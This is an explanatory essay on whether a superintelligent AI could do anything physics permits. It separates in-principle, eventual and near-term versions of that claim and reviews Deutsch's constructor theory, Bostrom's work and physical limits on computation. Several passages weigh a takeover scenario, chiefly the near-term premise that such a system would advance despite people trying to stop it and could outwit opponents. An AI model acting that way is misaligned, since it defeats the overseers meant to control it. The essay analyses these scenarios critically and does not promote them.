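# What a superintelligent AI could do: the claim that only physics would limit it, and the range of possible outcomes

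## The claim and its three versions

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far exceed people at virtually every kind of thinking. Researchers disagree about when one might arrive, whether anyone should build it, and what it could do. One well-known view is that it could do almost anything the laws of physics allow.

The milestone before superintelligence is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, defines it as an AI about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Today's models already beat people at many tasks and fall short at others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first system to reach that level to be far above the median at many tasks.

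The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess engine is far better than any person at chess, but it does not count because its ability is limited to that game, as *What is "superintelligence"?* explains on AISafety.info, a site by specialists and volunteers who want AI to have good effects.

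Bostrom's wording doesn't specify whether the machine has to outperform one gifted person or a whole laboratory. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years. It also finishes in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because better tools would make them more capable and so raise the standard over time. In the extreme case, they could build a superintelligence themselves and give it the problem.

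The choice of definition affects how much is left to argue about. A system that literally met the DeepMind bar in a laboratory science would do in one year what a research field does in ten, including the experiments, so the definition itself would settle much of the dispute about the system's powers. This does not seem to be the intended meaning, since the paper states elsewhere that many experiments cannot be hurried. The bar makes most sense as a measure of cognitive work, which leaves open whether cognitive work is enough.

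### How people state the claim, and how they qualify it

AISafety.info's *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* makes the boldest short statement of the claim, that such a system could achieve anything people can imagine humanity achieving, and more, "with the only hard limit being the laws of physics". This limit is set by the true laws, which may differ from current theories. Physicists have had to revise their theories before, as when relativity replaced Newton's account of gravity, and a superintelligence that found another gap might do things that now look impossible.

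Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, make a narrower claim in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's story about a superintelligence ends, in chapter nine, with the machine repurposing stars and building minds as large as stars. They call these particular technologies speculative. They think it is hard to say what a superintelligence would invent, but "an easier call" that its technology would "run close to the physical limits". They add that their argument does not depend on how close it would get.

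The claim matters for how good or bad the future could be. AISafety.info's *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* says that what happened to the world would depend on the goals such power served. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines "almost magical powers" being used well, but the same powers would make bad uses correspondingly worse.

Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if large collectives of AI systems count, and they see no proof that progress must stop soon after. Yet they write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They describe six kinds of limit: fundamental physics, such as the speed of light; real time, since experiments that can't be simulated accurately must run at their own pace; the time, energy and materials needed to rearrange matter; incomplete knowledge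 and imprecise measurement, which restrict prediction and control; the computational difficulty of some problems; and logic, since no procedure can answer some questions.

Read literally, the phrase "the only hard limit" contradicts this, because theorems of logic are not laws of physics and no machine could break them. But AISafety.info does not hold the literal reading. Its account of how powerful a superintelligence would become lists computational hardness and ignorance of remote parts of the universe among the fundamental limits, and its *Human-level is not the limit* says that such a system "wouldn't be infinitely intelligent, or capable of solving any problem".

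So nobody here is defending omnipotence. The disagreement is about how much the limits matter for the things people care about. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list of limits does little to resolve this, and it does not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. A limit can be real and make no practical difference. For example, no computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large to search, yet chess programs play superbly. Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can say today whether a superintelligence would cure all diseases or make fusion power work, which counts against both confident promises and confident dismissals.

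### Three versions

People who argue about the claim often have different claims in mind. It helps to separate three.

The in-principle version holds that someone who knew how could do anything physics permits. The physicist David Deutsch has defended a principle of this kind. This version leaves open whether anyone will ever have the necessary knowledge.

The eventual version holds that a superintelligence, given time and resources, would come close to the physical limits of technology. It developed from a conjecture about civilisation in general, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity* and named the Technological Completion Conjecture: as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, it will eventually deliver every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argued that the route matters little in the long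 run. Even if researchers neglect a technology for a century, general advances in instruments and understanding may make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is then enough. He called the end state technological maturity, meaning that capabilities are close to the maximum that is physically attainable. The AI version replaces many generations of engineers with a superintelligence.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. One technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Another might be achievable but never built, even if research continued in other directions. He also notes that having a capability does not mean using it.

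The near-term version is the one that alarms and excites people. On this view, a superintelligence starting with today's industry would come close to the physical limits within years, even if people tried to stop it.

For any single technology, the near-term version implies the eventual version, which implies the in-principle version. The implications do not hold in the other direction, as the example of reversing ageing shows. Young bodies exist, so physics permits the state that a treatment would aim for. If physics also permits a path from an old body to that state, the in-principle version is true of ageing. The eventual version could still be false, because the repair might require so many interacting corrections, in so many kinds of tissue, that no search ever finds a combination that works. The machines doing the research might also have goals unrelated to human bodies and never look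 for a treatment.

Suppose the search succeeds sixty years after it began. The eventual version is then true of ageing and the near-term version is false. Even a highly intelligent researcher could take that long. Genewein and colleagues count living organisms among the systems that may resist accurate simulation, and a researcher who cannot simulate a treatment has to give it to someone and wait. Testing directly whether it keeps people healthy for thirty more years takes thirty years. A very clever researcher might shorten the wait by finding early signs in the blood that predict the result, but only if such signs exist, which depends on biology.

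A great deal can hang on which version is true. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies something close to the near-term version to medicine: rejuvenation therapies become "realistic and imminent" once a superintelligence guides the science. (Opposition hardly comes into it, because he is describing a system that has turned out well and is helping.) He then asks what risk of universal death would be worth accepting in exchange, judged only by the life expectancy of people now alive. Without superintelligence he gives them 40 more years on average. With it, he supposes that everyone's chance of dying in a given year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which works out at roughly 1,400 years of further life. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

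(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends on the therapies. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing stays unaddressed and people gain only 20 years, for a total of 60 remaining years. Using 60 instead of 1,400 lowers the highest acceptable risk to about 33 per cent. His simplest model also assumes that the death rate falls at launch. If the therapies arrived sixty years later, the eventual version of the claim would have come true, but most of the people in the calculation would be dead.

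Debates about superintelligence often slide from one version of the claim to another. As the blog Astral Codex Ten (2025) summarizes the debate, sober critics object that feats such as building nanomachines from simple components, or transforming the economy in months, may be physically impossible. The speculators reply that a chimpanzee in a tree feels safe from people because it cannot conceive of a ladder or a helicopter, and that we may be in the chimpanzee's position. This is a good reply to anyone who judges what physics allows by what they can imagine, but it gives much less support to the near-term version. Building a helicopter takes mines, refineries, machine shops and a long history of failed designs, and an engineer with none of these could not build one in a week, however well she understood flight.

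### What the near-term version needs

Stated in full, the near-term version rests on five premises.

1. Physics permits the feats in question.
2. Minds can far exceed ours.
3. Greater intelligence yields the knowledge of how to perform the feats.
4. Someone, or some machine, can turn that knowledge into working things quickly.
5. Nobody stops it.

The in-principle version depends on the first premise and the assumption that knowledge is the only other thing missing. The eventual version depends on the first three premises and on enough time and materials, but long delays would not make it false. Only the near-term version depends on all five premises.

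The case for the second premise is perhaps the most straightforward. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. On their book's website, under *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this gap that an AI on present hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if it needed a thousand transistor operations for every neural spike. AISafety.info asks readers to imagine a billion perfectly coordinated geniuses working at a million times human speed. These illustrate what might be possible, but neither shows how much the extra thinking would achieve.

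This is the point critics dispute most. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, questions the assumption that wild technological progress is held up mainly by a shortage of extremely able workers. How long a technology takes also depends on how difficult it is, and a nuclear weapon is presumably harder to make than an axe. Yet people who discuss nanotechnology or Dyson spheres (structures that would capture the energy of a whole star) rarely try to work out how hard they would be to build. The criticism applies to the third and fourth premises together. It shows that their defenders have measured the AI's ability far more carefully than the difficulty of the technologies, but it doesn't show that the premises are false.

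As for the fifth premise, a superintelligence's power would depend partly on what people let it control. AISafety.info describes two extremes, a system sealed in a box with no resources and a system that runs a fully automated economy and can expand it. People might also intervene earlier. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown, after an accident or a public backlash, among the things that could hold AI back before it reaches superintelligence, though they think economic and military rivalry may prove stronger.

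Since the near-term version needs every premise, moderate doubts about each add up. If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. Proponents can fairly answer that the premises are not independent. A mind only slightly better than ours might get stuck at the third, fourth and fifth, but a vastly better one might need fewer experiments, find quicker ways to manufacture and outwit its opponents. Whether those three premises hold would therefore depend largely on the size of the gap in the second. Proponents can also point out that a superintelligence might need only a few of the technologies that physics permits to change the world completely, in which case the five premises would have to hold only for those few.

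## What "not forbidden by physics" means

The best-known defence of the in-principle version comes from the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, in chapter 3 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The newsletter in/congruent reprinted the passage in *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023). Deutsch sorts all conceivable transformations of physical objects into three groups. Some never happen because a law of nature rules them out, such as sending a message faster than light. Some happen without help, as when clouds of hydrogen collapse into stars. The rest happen only where the right knowledge is present. Air and water become a tree where genes hold the instructions, and raw materials become a radio telescope where people know how to build one.

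Deutsch holds that someone with the right knowledge could bring about any transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid.

### The argument

Deutsch argues by contradiction. Suppose no law of nature forbids some transformation, yet technology could never achieve it, no matter what people knew. That permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, and the explanation of this one would either be a law of nature or follow from one. The transformation would then be forbidden by a law, which contradicts the assumption.

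Many things will never happen, but for no deep reason, so "never" does not by itself imply a regularity. For example, perhaps nobody will ever build a full-size copy of Chartres cathedral out of chocolate. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, sets such accidents aside. Something people never do because they lack the knowledge or the money may still be possible. The argument concerns only obstacles that would remain no matter what anyone learned.

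The premise that every regularity has an explanation is philosophy rather than physics. Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* for *Physics Today*, calls Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping" and gives this line of reasoning as an example. Someone who thinks the world contains brute facts can reject the argument at this premise, but they would then have to accept the implausible view that some barrier, for no reason, defeats every method anyone could ever devise.

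In practice, the known laws also have consequences nobody has worked out. Some combination of chemical facts might make it impossible to repair an aged body, for example. Those facts would follow from the laws in textbooks, even though no textbook lists a law against rejuvenation, and Deutsch's principle would still be true. So the absence of a ban among the known laws doesn't show that a technology can be built. Deutsch similarly argues that physics as now formulated can show that a machine is impossible, but can't show that one is possible until somebody has designed it. He adds that disputes over controlled fusion, immortality and molecular assemblers have been "more about the participants' intuitions than science".

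### Constructor theory

Deutsch's remedy is constructor theory, a proposal to rebuild physics around which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why. Physicists usually start from an initial state and the laws of motion and predict what will happen. Deutsch illustrates the difference with an inventor trying to build a perpetual motion machine. If she learns only that the axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, she may waste years on better axles, but if she learns that a conservation law forbids the result, she can stop.

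A *task* in this theory is a transformation, defined by its inputs and outputs. The things transformed are called *substrates*. A *constructor* is anything that can cause the transformation and keep the ability to cause it again, such as a chemical catalyst or, roughly, a factory. Real constructors make errors and wear out, so Deutsch defines possibility as a limit. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no bound, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. Otherwise the task is impossible. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) gives the same definition in terms of a sequence of ever-better machines that can come arbitrarily close to a perfect constructor.

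A constructor must be able to repeat its work, so anyone who calls a task possible has to say what fuel and materials it consumes and what waste it leaves. Suppose a machine's battery runs flat on its hundredth run. The machine cannot do the job again, so it was not a constructor on that run. It therefore did not end the ninety-ninth run as a constructor either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first run. Counting a charged battery among the inputs avoids this problem.

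"Possible" in this sense differs considerably from its everyday meaning. As *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) points out, a possible task may never happen, because nobody may ever build the constructor or supply it with the right materials. Something can also happen occasionally without being a possible task. Dice players sometimes roll a seven, for example, but they can't do it on demand without cheating. By that standard, a few spontaneous recoveries from a cancer do not show that a reliable cure is possible.

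It also matters whether one device has to handle every case. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) distinguishes a single constructor that must work on any member of a class, without being told which member it has, from a different constructor for each member. In medicine, the first would be one pill that cures every patient without anyone examining them, and the second would be a treatment designed for each patient. Physics could permit the second and forbid the first, so "a cure for cancer is possible" is ambiguous until it specifies which kind of cure is meant.

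Constructor theory remains a conjecture, and Deutsch acknowledges that its principles may be false. One of them, the composition principle, bears directly on large engineering projects. Under this principle, a whole network of tasks is possible if every step is possible and each step's outputs are acceptable inputs for the next. Deutsch concedes that this may be only an approximation.

### Four hard cases

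All known laws of motion are reversible, in the sense that the final state of an isolated system fixes its earlier states, but this does not guarantee that anything could run a fire backwards. Suppose the only copy of a manuscript burns. If it burned in a perfectly sealed box, the ash, gas and heat inside would together still determine every word. In an ordinary fire, some of the light escapes into space, and nobody who starts later can catch up with it, so even a very clever reader might not be able to recover the text. Deutsch also expects some possible tasks to have impossible reverses. For example, machines can turn work entirely into heat, but the second law of thermodynamics forbids a machine whose only effect is to turn that heat entirely back into work.

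Physics permits someone to write the burned manuscript's words on blank paper, since anyone who knew them could do it, but it may forbid discovering them from what is left. The phrase "given the right knowledge" doesn't solve this problem, because the knowledge is what burned. Deutsch accepts an exception of this kind. In chapter 9 of the book, reposted online as *The Principle of Optimism*, he argues that people could discover a cure for every disease except certain types of brain damage that have dissipated the knowledge that makes up the patient's personality. If he is right, no doctor, however intelligent, could restore that personality.

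Energy raises a different issue. Deutsch considers turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into at least a mass *M* of gold, using no more than an energy *E*. Relativity makes this impossible whenever

*E* < (*M* − *m*)*c*².

Turning one tonne of hydrogen into two tonnes of gold takes at least 9 × 10¹⁹ joules, or 25 trillion kilowatt-hours, which is most of the electricity the world's power stations generate in a year. Deutsch presumes that no real machine would come close to that minimum. Someone with half the minimum energy could not do the task, but someone with a thousand times the minimum might be able to. *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014) therefore uses a separate term, "possible with side-effects", for tasks that physics permits if one ignores the resources they need.

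Much talk of what physics allows uses that looser sense. Deutsch would call a shortage of energy parochial, because it comes from the agent's circumstances and more knowledge might relieve it. That's fair, but the shortage still limits an agent that has to act this year with the power available now.

The phrase "anything physics allows" can mean *each* thing separately or *all* things together. A tonne of steel can become part of a bridge or part of a ship, but not both at once. In constructor theory, the composition principle applies to tasks performed side by side, each on its own substrate. It therefore covers making both parts from two tonnes of steel, but not from the same tonne. Deutsch notes that two tasks can also be possible together when neither is possible alone, for instance when one breaks a conservation law by exactly the amount that the other makes up. People's goals can also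 conflict. If two rulers each want the whole of an island, no amount of knowledge will satisfy them both unless it changes what they want.

The hardest case for the claim that only physics would limit AI involves time. A patient with a month to live might survive if her doctors had a certain molecule, which any competent chemist could make in a few days from a drawing of its structure. So physics permits saving her. But her doctors don't know the structure, and finding it may require slow experiments or a search too large for any computer to complete.

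Deutsch's wording allows for this. His principle covers transformations "in a given time with given resources", and he says that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". Learning is a physical process too, so if the task includes learning, the laws of physics may forbid finishing by the deadline. Anyone who says that a superintelligence could do anything physics permits has to decide whether it already has the knowledge it needs or has to find things out first. The principle is most convincing when the knowledge is already there, but a real machine would have to find things out.

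### Whether the principle is trivial

If "the right knowledge" means whatever knowledge would achieve the goal, the principle can seem to mean only that what can be done can be done. Deutsch somewhat encourages this suspicion when he writes that his conclusion about disease holds "equally trivially" for death from old age.

Deutsch can answer the charge that his principle is a tautology. The principle denies that there are things the laws of physics allow but human effort can never achieve, and many people have believed that there are. Some early nineteenth-century chemists, for example, doubted that anyone could make the compounds of living bodies without a living body. In *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, Deutsch (2007) rejects the related idea that every success has a hidden drawback. If he is right, anyone who says that people will never be able to do something, however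 much they learn, has to name the law that prevents it, which is a burden of proof that a tautology could not impose. It isn't enough to say that everyone has failed so far, or that people were not meant to succeed.

Yet the principle has little content unless people can always go on to acquire the knowledge in question. Deutsch writes that his wider thesis, that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, "would be contentless if there were fundamental limitations to the creation of knowledge". He then says flatly that there are none. The argument from regularities does not establish this, because it concerns only what someone could do with the knowledge. A treatment for ageing could be possible in this sense and still never be discovered. Deutsch uses a theory about minds to argue that discovery has no limit.

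### People as universal explainers

This theory also leads Deutsch to reject a common worry about AI, that AGIs might become so good at thinking that people would be to them as insects are to people. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation, and that the human brain, like any computer with a universal set of elementary operations, can run whatever any other computer can. He concludes that people can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

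Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. He thinks aliens might understand physics that people cannot, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about this in the interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replied that any special hardware for alien concepts would just be one more part of a brain, exchanging signals with the other parts. He argued that an artificial device could compute the same signals, and that a person could have the device added.

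This argument has a gap, because being able to run a program is different from understanding what the program understands. Deutsch tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably hold a human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, but nobody would conclude from this that apes can understand quantum mechanics. Universal hardware is therefore not enough. The argument also depends on the software, and on whether the human way of guessing and criticising explanations has any built-in limit. Deutsch thinks it has none. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that even most physicists can't make sense of quantum mechanics and accept it because it works. That shows that understanding is hard, which Deutsch would grant, but not that it must stop at some point, and nobody has a proof either way.

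Even if Deutsch is completely right, speed and memory may be all a machine needs to do what people fear or hope a superintelligence will do. Imagine a person who carries out a computer's program by hand, one step per second. A machine that performs a billion steps per second does in one second what takes her about 32 years. In principle she can compute anything the machine can, but she would be far too slow to control an aircraft. At the 10,000-fold advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, a machine would do a year of thinking in 53 minutes. Its opponents might be able to understand every one of its ideas, given time, and still always learn of them too late. The standard definitions of superintelligence don't require thoughts that people could never understand.

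The sociologist Harry Collins, a sceptic about AI science, gives some support to this reply. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that real discovery depends on belonging to a community of scientists. But he grants that in closed domains with clean data or fixed rules, computers can find things that people cannot, because computers have more endurance, speed and calculating power. One of his examples is protein folding, which is a scientific problem rather than a game.

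Deutsch answers that the technology that speeds up machines will speed up people too. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, and his doubt seems reasonable. An engineer can copy a program onto a faster chip, but nobody can do that with a brain. If the means of doing so arrived twenty years after the fast machines, a great deal could happen in between. Deutsch's own examples show how far equality in principle can be from equality in practice. He mentions an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin and whose brain is capable of it, but who never will, because he will never want it enough to put in the work of learning it.

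Deutsch has a separate argument that does bear on how powerful an AI could be. He believes that the more someone forces a person's creativity into a single obsessive channel, the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He counts AGIs as people, so on his view a machine that cared about only one thing would be a poor inventor. As evidence, he says that prehistoric societies that crushed new ideas made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. This is suggestive, but those societies suppressed invention itself, while a machine with one fixed aim might have every reason to invent.

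### From "could" to "will"

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is easy to confuse with Deutsch's principle. The conjecture forecasts what a civilisation will become able to do if its research continues, whereas Deutsch's principle concerns what someone with the knowledge could do. Deutsch describes his own optimism as a way of "explaining failure, not prophesying success".

Bostrom limits the forecast to "important basic capabilities", and to technologies that are consistent with material constraints as well as physical laws. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, applies it to all the technological capabilities that physics allows. This broader version is much harder to believe, because a civilisation might well learn to travel between the stars, which seems to be the sort of capability Bostrom has in mind, without ever building most of the engines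 that could take it there.

Bostrom takes the long view because useful information has tended to accumulate, so each generation starts ahead of the last. He also points out that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. We may not know where a traveller will be an hour after she sets off, but we can be confident that she will have arrived after five. This assumes that she keeps travelling, and Deutsch's account of prehistory suggests that continued progress can't be taken for granted. People with brains as good as ours apparently went thousands of centuries with hardly any technological progress. Bostrom also mentions stagnation, though he thinks the overall pattern is unmistakable.

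Technological maturity is the end state of this forecast. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom lists things a mature civilisation could do, including curing all diseases, reversing ageing, manufacturing with atomic precision and settling space. To judge in advance what belongs on the list, he relies on exploratory engineering, which uses established physics or simulation to work out how a system would behave before anyone can build it. He uses Eric Drexler's term for this, "theoretical applied science", and admits that it will not always give an uncontroversial answer. Even a mature civilisation would have to choose between the bridge and the ship, and it could not read the burnt manuscript if the information had been lost.

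Deutsch's principle gives good support to the in-principle version, which is nearly the same claim. It supports the eventual version only if someone keeps looking, the search succeeds, and there is no limit to what can be discovered. A superintelligence would presumably improve the odds of success, if it chose to look. But Deutsch's argument from regularities does not rule out Bostrom's own worry that a technology could be possible and still too difficult for any amount of effort to achieve.

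The principle does not support the near-term version. Deutsch calls a task pharaonic if it includes building the necessary machines and obtaining the materials for them, and he says that whether such a task is possible depends partly on local conditions. The near-term version is about pharaonic tasks with a deadline. Deutsch does describe a world with universal constructors, programmable machines able to perform any task that any programmable machine could perform. Wealth there would consist almost entirely of knowing what to tell them. Until such machines exist, he writes, the capacity of "relatively fixed installations" also limits wealth, so a superintelligence that began with today's industry would at first be limited by the capacity of today's installations.

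## How far physics lets a mind exceed the human brain

Thinking takes energy, space and time, whether in a brain or a computer, so the laws of physics limit minds. Physicists have calculated several of these limits, which bear on the second premise of the near-term version, that minds can far exceed ours.

### The energy cost of a thought

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever it held before. The laws of motion are reversible, so the old value can't simply vanish. It ends up in the random jostling of nearby molecules, which is heat. The least heat that erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) can produce is

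*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, applied the limit to the brain, which runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvins. Erasing a bit at that temperature costs 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can afford at most

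20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Carlsmith also estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to match the brain. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent.

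One arithmetic operation erases many bits, so the number of erasures can't be compared directly with the number of operations. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an efficient digital circuit of the present type erases 512 bits when it multiplies two eight-bit numbers. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts would power about 10¹⁹ of these multiplications a second, ten thousand times his central figure for the brain. The table shows how much computation each system does per joule. The chip in the table is Nvidia's B200, which performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts.

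| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| B200 chip | 4.5 × 10¹² |
| Brain, central estimate | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, high estimate | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Eight-bit multiplication at the Landauer limit | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

If the low estimate for the brain is right, chips are already more efficient than brains. It is well established that chips could become roughly 150,000 times more efficient before reaching the Landauer limit. How far brains are from that limit is less certain, because it depends on estimates of the brain's computation that Carlsmith treats as rough. If matching a brain took 10²¹ operations a second, a digital machine of this kind could not do it on 20 watts even at the Landauer limit. Evolution can also produce systems that come close to the limit. Carlsmith cites a finding that the machinery cells use to build proteins comes within about a factor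 of ten of it.

But a machine can use far more than 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre could run perhaps half a million B200s, allowing for cooling and other equipment. Together they would perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, or two million times Carlsmith's central figure. Engineers can therefore assemble far more raw computing power than a brain has without approaching any physical limit. They still need software that uses it well, enough memory and fast enough connections, none of which Carlsmith's estimates include.

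In principle, a computer could also avoid the Landauer limit. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so have no minimum energy use. But every real computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing information, so some minimum energy use remains.

### Lloyd's laptop

Energy limits speed as well. By a theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, a quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time

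*t* = *πħ* / 2*E*

to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), concluded that a computer can perform at most 2*E*/*πħ* operations a second, and he worked out the figure for an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its top speed is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

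Lloyd's laptop is unlikely ever to be built. To reach the maximum speed physics allows, it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A real device would have to run far more slowly or make nearly all its steps reversible.

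The speed limit is less secure than it looks, because Lloyd assumes that every operation takes the computer to a state fully distinguishable from the one before. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) describes a quantum system that doesn't work this way. Its state is a wave spread over many steps of a calculation at once, and the wave moves along those steps. However many operations the calculation contains, the system passes through only about three fully distinguishable states. The number of operations per second for a given energy can therefore grow without limit. Physicists still use the older bound, and *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) applies it to the total number of operations a system can perform. But Jordan's example shows that energy alone doesn't cap the speed of computation. A cap also requires limits on how densely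 matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel.

Physics supplies both. The Bekenstein bound says that a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

2*πRE* / (*ħc* ln 2) bits.

The Bekenstein bound limits one kilogram in a one-litre sphere to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole would reach that bound, and Lloyd estimates a far lower memory of 10³¹ bits for his hypothetical laptop of the same mass and volume.

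The speed of light limits a very large mind more than a small one. Light takes about 4.6 seconds to cross a distance equal to the Sun's diameter. In a computer of that size, a part running at a billion steps a second would finish more than four billion steps before a signal from the far side could reach it. Such a machine could have a few slow thoughts that involved all of it, or many fast ones in separate regions that had little access to each other's latest results. It would work more like a civilisation than a single mind. The limit is mild at smaller sizes. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal would take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer as wide as a small country could, in principle, pass signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

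### What evolution could not do

The human brain had to fit into a skull that could pass through a birth canal, run on the food an ape could gather, and be made of living cells. Neurons are noisy, so brains seem to use many of them to represent a quantity that a computer could store in one place. Carlsmith cites an estimate that about 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes on tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins. Brains also didn't evolve for most of the work people now give them. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a huge number of nerve signals, but a computer does it in a single operation.

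Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years to exploit what cells can do. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, although the signals they send last about a hundred times longer. This is a good reason to expect that copying the brain will be hard, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a designer who isn't limited by skull size or food supply could go further.

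Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that would grow as computers improved. Such a mind can take in several books in seconds, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. More hardware lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and it can move to a better computer. Developers can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. An organisation needs only enough computers to run a thousand copies of a trained program, whereas a hospital that wants a thousand surgeons has to find and train each one. The copies can then pool what they learn by sending each other updates to their internal settings.

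These advantages have limits. Copying a system doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, and how well many copies would work together is a separate problem. A record of someone else's actions can be a poor substitute for acting oneself, since it may not show what would have happened if they had acted differently. Genewein and colleagues also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general ideas partly because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of raw data may need such ideas less, and so may never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines many human ideas anyway, though perhaps not enough to solve this problem.

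### A perfect agent, and how to score it

Counting operations says nothing about how well a mind uses them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to measure that directly. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent, in their sense, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with a new observation and a numerical reward. A game of chess fits this description, and so does running a shop. An agent's score is

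*Υ* = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*,

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which by definition is never more than 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight. This builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

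The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment among infinitely many. A simple program that remembers which action has produced the most reward after each observation would score higher, because this method helps at least a little in almost every environment.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It begins with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation it adjusts the weights, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account everything that might follow. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute *K* in general. Real systems can approach its score but not exceed it.

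AIXI, the agent at that ceiling, does best on average but can still do worse than a fool in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty banknotes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Whoever says yes gets the note, and whoever says no loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and the stranger, who had planned this all along, shoots. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no and live. Even an ideal reasoner knows only what its evidence supports, so it is far from omniscient.

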